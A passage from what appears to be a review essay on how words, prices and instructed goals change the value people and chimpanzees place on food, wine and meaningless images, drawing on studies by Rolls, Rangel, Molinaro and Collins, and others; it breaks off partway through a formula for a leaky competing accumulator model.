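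A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Chimpanzees do better with symbols only after people have taught them the symbols and replaced the food with them. An older child or an adult can do this unaided, by thinking "point to the small one" while looking at the sweets. In Carlson and colleagues' first study, children with better verbal ability were more successful, which is consistent with this, though they may have had better self-control for other reasons. Deacon himself allowed that other species might develop some symbolic ability with enough outside support, and Sheba had a great deal of support.

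### A symbol with little pull of its own

In this task, the numerals changed how strongly food attracted the chimpanzees without becoming attractive themselves. Each correct choice of numeral brought sweets at once, so the chimpanzees had no need to value the numeral for its own sake, and Sheba's choices suggest that they did not. During training with gumdrops, she ate the sweets whenever she chose the numeral that matched them, so a 4 came with more food than a 1. If she had come to want the numerals as Parkinson's rats wanted their light, the larger numeral should have attracted her more, but in the reversed task she usually chose the smaller one.

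In Vlamings and colleagues' study with coloured lids, apes at first found the colour for the largest amount almost as hard to resist as food itself, because choosing it had earned them food. Before the reversed task, they had to choose this colour on every trial of three sessions in a row, and they received the largest amount as their reward. When the rule changed, they kept choosing it, and for the first ten sessions they did worse than chance although they could not see any food. Vlamings and colleagues think the apes needed time to overcome this habit.

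## Words and prices that change how food and drink taste

Boysen's chimpanzees chose better when numerals replaced sweets. In people, a word or a price can change how they respond to food or drink while they smell or taste it. Dayan describes taste as an early estimate that later information can revise, and that information might include a description. Experimenters have tested this by giving people the same odour, broth or wine under different descriptions.

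### An odour with two names

People may take the smell of isovaleric acid for ripe cheese or sweat. In *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing* (2005), De Araujo, Rolls and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 men as they smelled the acid mixed with cheddar flavouring for eight seconds at a time. During each smell, a screen showed the words "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". The men then rated the smell's pleasantness and intensity, each from −2 to +2. On other trials, they smelled clean air under the same two labels, or one of two reference odours.

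| What the men smelled | Words on the screen | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test odour | Cheddar cheese | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Test odour | Body odor | −0.86 | 0.64 |
| Clean air | Cheddar cheese | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| Clean air | Body odor | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Pleasant reference odour | Flowers | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Unpleasant reference odour | Burned plastic | −0.49 | 0.20 |

The less flattering name lowered the test odour's pleasantness rating by 0.76, making it less pleasant than the odour the researchers had chosen as unpleasant. The name had no reliable effect on intensity. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, where it adjoins the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, responded more strongly to the odour when the men read "cheddar cheese". Activity there and in the amygdala correlated with their pleasantness ratings.

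The effect of the name does not seem to come from people inhaling less of something they believe to be body odour. De Araujo and colleagues measured the breathing of 11 people outside the scanner and found no difference between the two names in the first two seconds. Weaker sniffing should also have made the odour seem less intense, but people did not find it less intense when it was called body odour.

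The results for clean air are harder to interpret. Changing the name moved the ratings of air by 0.42, more than half as much as it moved the ratings of the real odour. The men may have imagined a smell, or they may have rated what the words led them to expect. De Araujo and colleagues argue that the names altered the perceived pleasantness and not just the ratings, because the same brain areas respond to pleasant odours that have no label. But activity in the frontal area followed the ratings even when there was nothing to smell, and the researchers suggest that this area may be closely involved in rating. Activity in the amygdala is better evidence that the names affected smelling, since it followed the ratings only when an odour was present.

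### Broth and wine

Grabenhorst, Rolls and Bilderbeck (2008), in *How cognition modulates affective responses to taste and flavor*, did a similar experiment with 12 people and monosodium glutamate (MSG), which gives broth its savoury taste. The participants read either "rich and delicious taste" or "MSG" as the solution entered their mouths. When the researchers added a vegetable odour, the descriptions were "rich and delicious flavor" and "boiled vegetable water". People found both liquids more pleasant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.003) but no more intense when the description was "rich and delicious", according to Rolls (2009) in *Functional neuroimaging of umami taste*. A glutamate industry body helped to fund that review.

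Participants were still attending to the liquid, since they rated a stronger solution as less pleasant than a weaker one with the same label. The medial orbitofrontal cortex responded more to the vegetable flavour when it had the richer description, and its activity rose with the pleasantness ratings (r = 0.86). The descriptions also changed responses in the ventral striatum and in the pregenual cingulate cortex, which lies just in front of the bend of the corpus callosum. The researchers found no such change in the insula, which contains the primary taste cortex.

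Price can also change how pleasant a drink tastes, even though it gives less information about the drink than a description like "boiled vegetable water" does. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann and colleagues (2008) told 20 people that they were tasting five wines and gave them the price of each. There were only three wines, two of which appeared twice, one at $5 and $45 and the other at $10 and $90. The participants rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more, and their medial orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to it.

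Antonio Rangel, one of the experimenters, thinks this is a sensible way for a brain to work. In Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, Rangel argues that it makes sense to combine the evidence of the senses with other information about an experience, and most people rightly believe that dearer wines tend to be better. A simple way to write the idea is

P = wT + (1 − w)E

where T is how pleasant the wine is on taste alone, E is how pleasant its price leads the drinker to expect it to be, and w is the weight on taste. If T is 5 and w is 0.8, a price that suggests an 8 gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, and a price that suggests a 2 gives 4.4.

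Nine years later, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the wine experiment with 30 people and prices from €3 to €18. On average, participants rated the same wine 4.19 when it was priced at €3 and 5.21 at €18. A week later they tasted the wines without prices and gave them 5.03. The low price had therefore lowered ratings by 0.83 points, while the high price had raised them by only 0.18. In terms of the formula, people expected an €18 wine to be about as good as these wines were, and a €3 wine to be much worse. The comparison with the blind tasting is less reliable than the comparison between the two prices, because people may give different ratings on a different day.

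A high price can also put buyers off. A person who would pay at most €10 for a bottle won't want to buy it at €18, however good they expect it to taste. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* (2020) describes an earlier scanning experiment in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the most a person would pay for a food, while activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex varied with that amount minus the price. Schmidt and colleagues made participants pay for the wine on some trials but not others, and paying made no difference to how pleasant they found it. So the price affected their ratings as a sign of quality rather than as a cost.

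### The route from a word to the striatum

Edmund Rolls, who worked on both the odour and the broth experiments, explains them by proposing that the brain processes food in stages. The primary taste cortex represents what is in the mouth and how strong it tastes, and the orbitofrontal cortex represents how rewarding it is. The best evidence comes from recordings made as macaques ate or drank their fill of one food, which Rolls, Zhang and Feng (2025) review in *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation*. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex gradually stopped responding to that food but still responded to others, while cells in the primary taste cortex kept responding as before.

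Rolls proposes that words act on the second stage. Areas of the prefrontal cortex hold the description in short-term memory and send a steady signal to the orbitofrontal cortex, which makes some of its cells more responsive to the taste. The orbitofrontal cortex then passes the altered value to the cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, where it can influence what the person does.

*The orbitofrontal cortex and beyond* (Rolls and Grabenhorst, 2008) reviews experiments in which people tasted the same glutamate solution after being told to judge either its pleasantness or its intensity. Judging pleasantness increased the response in the medial orbitofrontal and pregenual cingulate cortex, and judging intensity increased it in the insula. When the stimulus was a jasmine odour, the instruction began to affect brain activity before the odour arrived. In *Attentional modulation of affective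 versus sensory processing*, Grabenhorst and Rolls (2010) looked for the source of this effect. They found that activity in the front part of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more closely correlated with activity in the orbitofrontal and cingulate areas when people attended to pleasantness.

The evidence for the steps in this route varies in strength.

| Step | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
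| Description → rating | Experimenters changed the description and kept the food the same | Cause |
| Description → orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex, striatum | The same experiments, with brain scans | Cause, though not by which path |
| Lateral prefrontal → orbitofrontal cortex | Activity in the two rose and fell together during an attention task | Correlation |
| Orbitofrontal cortex → cingulate cortex and striatum | Nerve fibres between them | A possible path |
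| Activity in these areas → rating | The two rose and fell together | Correlation |

Studies of damage to the orbitofrontal cortex show that the region matters for value. Rolls and Grabenhorst describe monkeys with this damage that kept choosing an object after it had stopped bringing food. Eating their fill of a food also affected these monkeys less than it affected healthy ones. But these experiments did not involve descriptions.

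Schmidt and colleagues tried to establish the last step with a statistical method called mediation analysis, which divides the effect of price on ratings into a part associated with activity in a brain area and a remainder:

c = c′ + ab + cov(a, b)

Here c is the total effect of price on the rating, and c′ is the remainder. a is the effect of price on activity in the area, and b is the relation between that activity and the rating once price is taken into account. The last term, the covariance, is positive if people with a large a tend to have a large b. The ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior prefrontal cortex each accounted for some of the price effect, but c′ remained significant. Among 17 participants who had also done a gambling task, those whose reward areas responded more to winning money showed a larger effect of price on those areas.

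Because the researchers set the prices but did not manipulate brain activity, *a* is a causal effect and *b* is still a correlation. The analysis would give the same result if a participant decided while sipping that an €18 wine deserved a high mark, and that decision raised activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

Other findings suggest that Rolls's stages are less separate than the broth experiment implied. Schmidt and colleagues found that a high price did increase the insula's response to wine. *Attentional modulation in human primary olfactory cortex* (Zelano and colleagues, 2005) found that one part of the primary olfactory cortex responded more when people attended to their sniffs, while another part responded equally either way. Perhaps people pay closer attention to a wine they believe is expensive, which would change early sensory responses even if those areas don't represent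 the wine's value.

### Dieters who refuse what tastes good

A dieter has to change the value of a cake before eating it, whereas a label changes the value of something already in the mouth. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Rangel proposed that the dieter's task involves a similar influence from one part of the prefrontal cortex on another. They asked 37 people who said they were dieting to rate 50 foods for taste and, separately, for healthiness. In the scanner, the dieters chose between each food and a reference food they had rated neutral on both, knowing they would have to eat one of their choices.

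Nineteen of the dieters often turned down food that was tasty but unhealthy, while the other 18 mostly chose by taste. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value people put on a food when choosing. This activity reflected both taste and health in the first group, but only taste in the second. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people exercised self-control, and its activity correlated with activity in the ventromedial area. Hare and colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral area adjusts the value signal in the ventromedial area to include health.

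Suppose a cake scores +2 for taste and −2 for health. A dieter who gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0 values it at 2 and eats it. If the weight on health rises to 1.2, the cake still scores +2 for taste, but its value falls to 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 and the dieter refuses it.

The two groups differed before the experiment, so other differences between them could explain the result. In 2011, Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Rangel reduced this problem by using people who were not dieting and telling them when to think about health. The reminders led to healthier choices and made the ventromedial area more responsive to healthiness. Silvia Maier and colleagues reported in 2015 that acute stress had roughly the opposite effect. Stressed people gave more weight to taste, and activity in their ventromedial and dorsolateral areas was less closely linked. The interventions in both experiments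 changed people's choices, but the evidence that one brain area influenced the other was again correlational.

Stimulating the dorsolateral area has given mixed results. In 2009, Mickael Camus and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the area on the right side and found that people then offered less money for foods. If the area only restrained appetite, disrupting it should have made tempting foods worth more to them. Cassandra Lowe and colleagues got a result closer to that prediction in 2014, when disrupting the area on the left side made women crave snacks more and eat more of them. In 2019, Jemma Sedgmond and colleagues tried to reduce appetite by combining a weak electric current through the area with training in self-restraint, but the current had no effect on food craving or on how much people ate. The first two experiments show that the dorsolateral area can affect the value of food,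 but they did not test whether it does so through the ventromedial area.

### Pleasure, the report of it, or the choice

Baba Shiv, another of the wine experimenters, told Stanford News (2008) that price is "changing people's experiences with a product". A sceptic could reply that it changes only what people say. The tasters had just seen the price, and someone unsure how good a wine is may reasonably rate it higher if it costs $90. The brain scans do not settle this, because Frömer and colleagues found that the brain's value network can also respond to how well an item fits an instruction.

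If the ventral striatum signals reward prediction errors, a high price should make its response to the wine smaller, because the drinker already expects something good. If a wine is worth 5, expecting 4 gives an error of 5 − 4 = 1, and expecting 6 gives an error of 5 − 6 = −1. But Schmidt and colleagues observed a larger response to the expensive wine. Either the price had raised the reward itself, or the activity reflected something other than the error, which they mention could be wanting. Brain scans are also slow enough that the response to the price could overlap with the response to the wine.

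The dieting experiments measured people's choices but almost nothing about their pleasure. A person who refuses cake for health reasons may still expect to enjoy it, and in the example above only the weight on health changed. In the label experiments, nobody had to work for the odour or the broth, so we don't know whether a better name would have made people try harder to get either one.

Rolls doubts that pleasure and motivation are often separate in practice. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he points out that when people have eaten a lot of one food, they rate it as less pleasant and stop eating it. He writes, "We want because we like". On this view, a word that changes a food's reward value in the orbitofrontal cortex changes both how pleasant the food is and how much people want it.

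Research on liking in animals makes the inference less safe, because animals can want something more without liking it more. A stronger response to expensive wine across a large area such as the ventral striatum could therefore mean more wanting, more liking or both. Berridge measures liking by the movements of an animal's mouth and face. Rolls objects that these movements may be reflexes that reveal little about pleasure, since animals with only a brainstem still make them, as do babies born without most of the brain.

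However, the salt-starved rats made the same movements when they saw a metal lever, before any salt reached their mouths. So in an intact rat, the movements can depend on memory and bodily need as well as taste. This makes it more plausible that information could change liking itself in people, though a price does not change the body's needs as a sodium shortage does. Rolls and colleagues also warn against reasoning from rats to people about taste, because being full affects taste responses at a much earlier stage of brain processing in rodents than in monkeys.

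Drugs may be a better way to separate pleasure from the report of it. Rolls cites experiments in which naltrexone, an opioid-receptor blocker, made sugar solutions less pleasant to people, though they could still tell the solutions apart. Researchers could give people the drug and then have them taste the same wine at two prices. The drug should narrow the gap between the two ratings if a high price increases opioid-dependent pleasure, but leave it unchanged if people are only giving the mark they think an expensive wine deserves.

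## Meaningless images that people are told to treat as goals

Wine and cheese have some value to people before anyone describes them, so a stricter test of what words can do uses something that nobody has a reason to want. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) told people to aim for a particular fractal, an intricate abstract pattern, then tested whether they learned from getting it as they would from a reward.

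Participants lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose between two options, one of which led to the good outcome more often. In one condition, the good outcome was points. In the other, it was a fractal that the researchers had labelled as the goal just before the choice, and the bad outcome was a second fractal. Both fractals were new on every trial, so neither could gain value through repeated pairing with something good, the way the light did for Parkinson's rats. An earlier version of the paper, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), calls these goals "one-shot" because people saw each image only once.

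People learned from the fractals, though less efficiently than from points. Reaching a goal fractal and earning points produced similar signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, and a whole-brain comparison found no difference between the two. In one region, the dorsomedial striatum, the prediction error signal after goal fractals was not statistically significant. This is at most a hint that the fractals were a little less rewarding than points, since the two signals may not reliably differ.

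Stronger activity in the prefrontal cortex while people took in the goal was associated with more reliable reward signals when they reached it. McDougle and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex represents the current goal and shapes how the older reward circuits respond to an outcome. Rolls proposes a similar route for descriptions of food. The evidence is again correlational, and paying more attention might produce both a stronger prefrontal response and a clearer reward signal.

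### Three reasons for learning less from an image

People might learn less from a goal image than from a point because they sometimes forget which image was the goal, because remembering it takes up memory they need for the task, or because the image is less rewarding. Molinaro and Collins looked for evidence of each explanation in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (2023).

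Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, such as vegetables or famous monuments, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. The right key always produced the good outcome. In some blocks of trials this was "+1" on the screen, and in others it was a fractal labelled "Goal" at the start of the trial. The label had gone by the time the fractal reappeared as feedback, so participants had to remember which fractal was the goal. They also had to press another key to "collect" each point or goal image, which showed whether they had recognised it. The 90 people in one experiment saw new fractals on every trial, while the 93 in the other had the same goal and nongoal fractals throughout.

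| | Points | Goal images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, new fractals on every trial | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, same two fractals throughout | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| How rewarding it felt from 1 to 5, new fractals | 3.69 | 3.49 |
| How rewarding it felt from 1 to 5, same two fractals | 3.60 | 3.41 |

Forgetting the goal explains little of why participants learned less well. They rarely collected the wrong image, and those who were worse at recognising goal images than points were not the ones whose learning suffered most.

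Memory load explains much more, since keeping the same two fractals cut the gap in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.03. But it may not explain everything. In a separate memory test, participants watched a series of letters and pressed a key when a letter matched the one a set number of steps back. People with better scores learned faster from both points and new fractals, but their scores did not predict how much slower they learned from fractals than from points.

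Some evidence also supports the third explanation. At the end of each experiment, participants said that getting a goal image had felt slightly less rewarding than getting a point. But this difference was about 0.2 whether the fractals changed or stayed the same, while the gap in accuracy was more than four times as large when they changed. A weaker feeling of reward therefore can't explain most of the difficulty with new fractals.

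In the experiment with fixed fractals, participants also rated how much they liked each image on a five-point scale. Before they heard about the task, they liked the future goal image only 0.05 points more than the other, which is not a reliable difference. By the end, the difference was 0.65 points. Participants may have come to like the goal image because it had become rewarding. But they had also seen it more often, since they usually pressed the right key, and people tend to like what is familiar.

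### A smaller reward or slower learning

Molinaro and Collins described the learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which they applied to Q, the value of pressing a particular key for a particular picture:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(r − Q(old))

α is again the learning rate, and the reward, r, is 1 for a point and 0 for a failure. For a goal image, r is ρ (rho), a number that the researchers estimated from each person's choices. If ρ is less than 1, goal images are worth less than points. The average estimate was 0.94 when the fractals stayed the same and 0.71 when they changed.

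Suppose α is 0.5, Q starts at 0, and the participant forgets nothing between trials, although the researchers' model allows for forgetting. The first correct press with new fractals raises Q to 0 + 0.5 × (0.71 − 0) = 0.355, and the second raises it to 0.355 + 0.5 × (0.71 − 0.355) = 0.5325. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the goal image were worth as much as a point but the participant learned from it more slowly.

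| Correct presses so far | Points (r = 1) | Same fractal (r = 0.94) | New fractals (r = 0.71) | Full reward but slower learning (r = 1, α = 0.355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1 |

The model uses the softmax rule, in which the probability of choosing each key is proportional to e raised to the power βQ. A higher β makes the participant more likely to pick the key with the highest value. If β is 5 and the other two keys are still worth 0, a participant who has been right once will choose the same key again 86% of the time after a point and 75% of the time after a new fractal.

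The last two columns start out the same and are hard to tell apart from a short series of choices, but they have different implications. A lower r means that the image is a weaker reward, while a lower α means that the person learns less from it, even though it may be just as rewarding. With new fractals, the best-fitting model had a lower learning rate for goal images, and a model with a smaller reward came a close second. With fixed fractals, the model with a smaller reward fitted best, but the 95% range for ρ ran from 0.69 to 1.21, so a goal image may have been worth more than a point to some people.

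Molinaro and Collins also report that people with a lower ρ showed a larger gap between points and goal images (with fixed fractals, the correlation was −0.64). This adds little support, because the researchers estimated ρ from the same choices that produced the gap.

### From a list of goals to a single rule

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) offers an explanation of why fixed goals are easier. At first, a person holds the goal in working memory, the small store that keeps information in mind for immediate use, and compares each outcome with it. This lets almost anything serve as a goal straight away but leaves less memory for learning which key to press. If the goals stay the same, the person can replace them with a short rule, such as "purple images are good". The rule then passes into long-term memory and takes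 little effort to apply. Molinaro and Collins call this reward function compression.

They tested the idea in six experiments, including reanalyses of the two with changing and fixed fractals. The reanalysis confirmed that people seldom misjudged the outcome. Even with new fractals on every trial, 95% of responses at the collecting stage were correct, compared with 98% for points. By the last two times a picture appeared in a block, accuracy was 93% with points and 82% with new fractals, according to the 2025 preprint. In the experiment with fixed fractals, it was 93% with points and 92% with fractals, so accuracy with fractals had almost entirely caught up.

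If working memory limits this kind of learning, having more goals should make it harder. In a new experiment, 54 students learned from one, two, three or four pairs of goal and nongoal fractals in different blocks. Accuracy fell by nearly four percentage points for each extra pair. With four pairs, the students did about as well as participants in the earlier experiment did in their first block with new fractals on every trial. Even with one pair, they did slightly worse than with points.

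Surprisingly, the number of pairs mattered even though participants never had to remember more than one. Each trial began by showing the current pair and its labels, and participants recognised the goal equally well however many pairs there were. They seem to have kept track of earlier goals anyway, perhaps to work out what the goals had in common. But the fractals might also have interfered with one another in memory, which would make learning harder even if participants weren't looking for a rule.

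The next experiment separated these possibilities by keeping the number of images the same and changing how easily a rule could describe them. In each block, the 51 participants who passed the attention checks saw eight simple figures, four of which were goals. Each figure had one of two shapes and one of two colours, and was either full or empty.

| Type of block | Goal images | Nongoal images |
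|---|---|---|
| Compressible | Full purple square, full yellow square, full purple triangle, full yellow triangle | Empty purple square, empty yellow square, empty purple triangle, empty yellow triangle |
| Incompressible | Full orange diamond, full green circle, empty green diamond, empty orange circle | Full green diamond, full orange circle, empty orange diamond, empty green circle |

In the compressible block, a person can ignore shape and colour and remember only "full". In the incompressible block, knowing that a figure is full does not help, since two of the four full figures are goals and two are not. Knowing that it is also orange does not help either, since the full orange diamond is a goal and the full orange circle is not. A figure in this block is a goal if it has an odd number of the three features "full", "orange" and "diamond", but hardly anyone would find this rule during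 the task, and applying it would take more effort than remembering "full".

Accuracy was higher in compressible blocks, by somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points. People had seen the goal images equally often in both types of block, so familiarity can't explain the difference. They also had more trouble recognising the goals in incompressible blocks, which could have misled them about which key was right. But accuracy was still higher in compressible blocks after the researchers accounted for recognition errors the last time the same picture had appeared.

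The researchers used the time people took to collect a goal image to gauge how automatically they recognised it. This time fell from 422 milliseconds in the first set of blocks to 316 in the second, when the same goal images returned with new pictures to learn. It fell faster when the goals were compressible. Differences in collecting speed between conditions also correlated with differences in learning, while the speed of choosing a key correlated little or not at all. A model in which slower collecting lowered α fitted people's choices at least as well as one with a separate learning rate for each condition.

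This fits the idea that a quick rule leaves more memory for learning, but learning could instead make people quicker. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that people who have learned the right key expect to see the goal image, and that this expectation alone could make them collect it sooner. Their theory also lacks a formal model of how people find the rule or move it into long-term memory.

The paper connects compression with value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for the way people drift towards simple measures of success and neglect the richer values behind them. A person who takes up walking for their health may end up caring mostly about their step count. On the compression account, the count is attractive partly because it takes little thought to check. The experiments did not test this, because in a compressible block the simple rule was exactly right and participants lost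 nothing by following it. A step count, by contrast, leaves out part of what the walker originally wanted.

### Repeated goals and contradictory labels

Molinaro and Collins tested whether a goal image becomes more rewarding each time a person reaches it. They gave 51 people six pictures, divided into three groups. The feedback was the same pair of fractals on 75%, 50% or 25% of trials, depending on the picture group, and a completely new pair on the rest. If repetition alone gave an image value, people should have learned best with the most familiar fractals. Accuracy showed no reliable trend, at 0.66, 0.61 and 0.64 respectively. It was 0.81 when the feedback was points.

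The researchers conclude that repetition does not help when there are too many goals to compress. Repetition may still matter, because new fractals kept memory under strain throughout the block, and the benefit of a familiar image may have been too small to detect. People did improve in the experiment with one fixed goal, where both repetition and a simple rule were available.

In the last experiment, another 51 people learned some pictures with a pair of fractals whose labels stayed the same. For other pictures, the two fractals swapped labels, so each was the goal on half the trials and the nongoal on the other half. A third set of pictures had two pairs of fractals with consistent labels, and each pair appeared half as often.

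| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pair, consistent labels | 0.62 |
| Two pairs, consistent labels | 0.61 |
| One pair, labels that swapped | 0.55 |

Swapping the labels made learning worse, even though the current labels were on the screen at the start of every trial, so the earlier labels still had an effect. The image may have kept its earlier value, or people may only have remembered that it had been the goal before. People misidentified the goal more often when the labels had swapped, but confusion is probably not the whole explanation, because those who had the most trouble identifying the goal were not reliably those whose learning suffered most.

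### How value could help to find the rule

To compress a set of goals, a person has to discover which features matter. Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, where they asked 33 people to learn which fruit various cartoon characters preferred. The characters differed in colour, stripe direction and mouth direction. Only two of these features mattered in each block, and participants did not know which. They earned more money if they learned quickly.

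Someone who treats every character as a separate case has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases to learn, but ignoring the irrelevant feature reduces this to 2 × 2 = 4. The researchers fitted both strategies to people's choices, and the four-case strategy described them better in 212 of 449 blocks. It was more common in blocks that people learned quickly, and people used it more as they gained experience.

Nobody could know at the start which feature to ignore, so the researchers also built a model with four parallel learners. One used all three features, and each of the others used a different pair. Learners that predicted more accurately had more influence over the next choice, so the model came to rely on the pair of features that best predicted reward. Cortese and colleagues found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracks the value of options, was involved in selecting the relevant features,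 partly through its connection with the visual cortex, but they don't claim that the brain carries out the model's exact calculation.

A second experiment tested whether value helps cause the selection. The researchers rewarded people when activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for a particular feature. Afterwards, people's decisions relied on the shorter strategy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature's value themselves.

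The same process could explain why some goal sets are easier to compress. Suppose a person sees every figure equally often and tracks the proportion of times each feature comes with success. In the compressible block, "full" scores 1, "empty" scores 0, and each colour and shape scores 0.5, so "full" stands out as the feature to remember. In the incompressible block, every feature scores 0.5 and none stands out. Molinaro and Collins mention attention to particular features as one way compression might work, but they have not tested it. Also, Cortese's participants were simplifying the situations in which they acted, whereas Molinaro's were simplifying the outcomes they were trying to get.

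### A reward, or a sign of having done well

These experiments show that people can learn from a meaningless image as soon as they are told it is a goal. Molinaro and Collins conclude that such images are goal-dependent rewards, which they treat as a third class alongside primary rewards and conditioned reinforcers.

Participants may only want to feel capable, escape boredom or please the experimenter. If so, they value the fractal only as a means to that. Rigoli raises the same doubt about people who read out words in a laboratory.

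Brain signals can't show whether the fractal is itself a reward or only tells participants that they have done well. Suppose that doing well is worth 10 to a participant who expects to be right half the time, so the value before feedback is 5. If the fractal is itself the reward, the prediction error when it appears is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. If the fractal has no reward of its own but shows that the participant has done well, the error is 0 + 10 − 5 = 5. The striatum would respond the same way in both cases. Similarly, in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, the value network responded when people chose the worst item, but this does not show that they wanted bad items.

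The objection also applies to points. "+1" is only a mark on a screen, and the students in the online experiments received course credit for taking part. If points and fractals are both signs of success, people may learn better from points because they are familiar and easy to read. This would explain why the gap in learning nearly disappeared when the fractals stayed the same.

*When 0 is good* (Pan, Molinaro and Collins, 2025) shows how easily an instruction can change what such a sign means. In some blocks, the experimenters told 90 people that "+0" was the goal and "+1" meant failure. People still learned well, with 77% accuracy, compared with 83% when "+1" was the goal. Few of them can have found "+0" attractive before the experiment, and they only had to remember that, for now, it meant they were right.

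Participants may even have learned without treating the outcome as a reward. Pan and colleagues found that a model combining working memory and habit described people's choices better than one combining working memory and reward learning. The habit part of the model strengthens whatever key a person presses for a picture, even when the result is bad. This explains why people with six pictures to learn tended to repeat mistakes that had never earned them the goal, which reward learning does not predict. If this model is right, someone can learn from a goal image by remembering which key was right, even if the image is not rewarding.

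This weakens the test of new actions. When a rat learns to press a lever for a light, that is good evidence that the light itself motivates the rat to some degree, because nobody has told it to try for the light. Human participants have agreed to find the right keys, so they can use any outcome that identifies the right key. The striatal response to McDougle's fractals is some evidence that more than memory was involved, but the response could equally reflect a reward for success or a reward for the image.

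The growing preference for a fixed goal image is harder to explain as obedience alone, because the task did not require anyone to like the image. Explaining it does not require a third class of rewards either. If people enjoy being right, the image came just before something enjoyable on most trials, so it could have gained value as the light did when it came before sugar. This does not explain how fractals that appear on only one trial could have value. The instruction may give them value for a moment, while a familiar fractal may gradually become a conditioned reinforcer.

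### After the instruction lapses

The clearest way to test whether an image's value outlasts the goal would be to cancel the instruction and see whether people still wanted the image. No one seems to have done this. McDougle's fractals disappeared after one trial, so the experiment could not test whether they kept their value. Molinaro and Collins asked people at the end of the task how much they liked the images, but did not first tell them that the images no longer counted, or give them a chance to work for them. The experiment with swapped labels comes closest, because an old label affected learning after a new one had replaced it, but each image was still part of the task and would soon be the goal again.

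The test that Burke and colleagues gave their rats could be adapted for people. After a session with fixed fractals, an experimenter could announce that the task was over and give participants two new keys, one that showed the old goal image and one that showed the old nongoal image. Participants who preferred the first key would be working for an image that no longer carried information about their performance. The experimenter could present the keys as part of an unrelated study to rule out the possibility that participants chose the goal image out of politeness.

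If goal images are only signs of success, people should press the two keys about equally often. If compression has stored a lasting value in long-term memory, they should prefer the old goal image, and more strongly after a compressible set of goals than after an incompressible one. This preference might extend to new images that fit the rule, such as a full green star after a block in which all the goals were full. A preference for only the familiar image would look more like ordinary conditioned reinforcement.

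Such an experiment would still not show whether an image can satisfy anyone. In the existing tasks, the next trial began after a fixed time whether or not the participant had reached the goal, so nobody could stop searching once they had reached it. An experimenter could instead let people keep searching for as long as they liked and record whether they stopped when the goal image appeared.

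## Reaching a goal that brings no reward of its own

People neither want nor avoid a fractal until an experimenter mentions it. Goals are easier to tell from rewards when the goal is to find something unattractive, or when a person can get closer to finishing one step of a job without getting closer to finishing the whole job.

### Choosing the worst of four products

In most experiments on choice, participants have to pick the option they like best. The most rewarding option therefore also fits the instruction, so a brain signal that seems to track reward may instead track how well an option fits the goal, which is called goal congruency. Memory researchers had met a similar problem. People answer faster when both items were common if they have to say which one they saw more often, but faster when both were rare if they have to say which one they saw less often.

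Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav separated an option's reward value from its fit with the goal in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* by changing the instruction. Participants first rated from 0 to 10 how much they would like to have various consumer products. They then saw four products at a time and chose the one they liked most in one block of trials and the one they liked least in another. Thirty people did this at a computer and another 30 in a brain scanner.

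Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, which could mean that the prospect of reward speeds them up. In that case, good options should also speed up the choice of the worst, but they slowed it down. Converted to percentages, the first study's results imply that people took about 28% less time to choose the best option from the most attractive sets than from the least attractive, and about 52% more time to choose the worst. In the scanner, the figures were 32% less and 46% more. Once the researchers accounted for whether people had been told to choose the best or the worst, the attractiveness of the set had no reliable effect on speed.

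These choices were hypothetical, so participants may have concentrated on the instruction because they had no product to look forward to. In a follow-up, participants received one of the products, depending on which items they had picked as best or worst. Attractiveness still had no effect on speed (p = 0.84), and fit with the goal still explained the response times best. In another follow-up, participants chose only the worst item, and attractive sets slowed them too, so the reversal did not depend on a contrast with the more usual task of choosing the best.

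### A race between the options

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav explain the response times with a leaky competing accumulator, a model in which the options race towards a threshold. Each option has a level of activity, A, which grows as evidence for choosing it comes in. The first option to reach the threshold wins, and the time it takes determines the response time. *Testing predictions of a model for flexible goal-directed decision-making* (2024) contains the rule for updating activity, which for a single option amounts to

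A(new) = A + I − kA − w × (total activity of the other options) + noise

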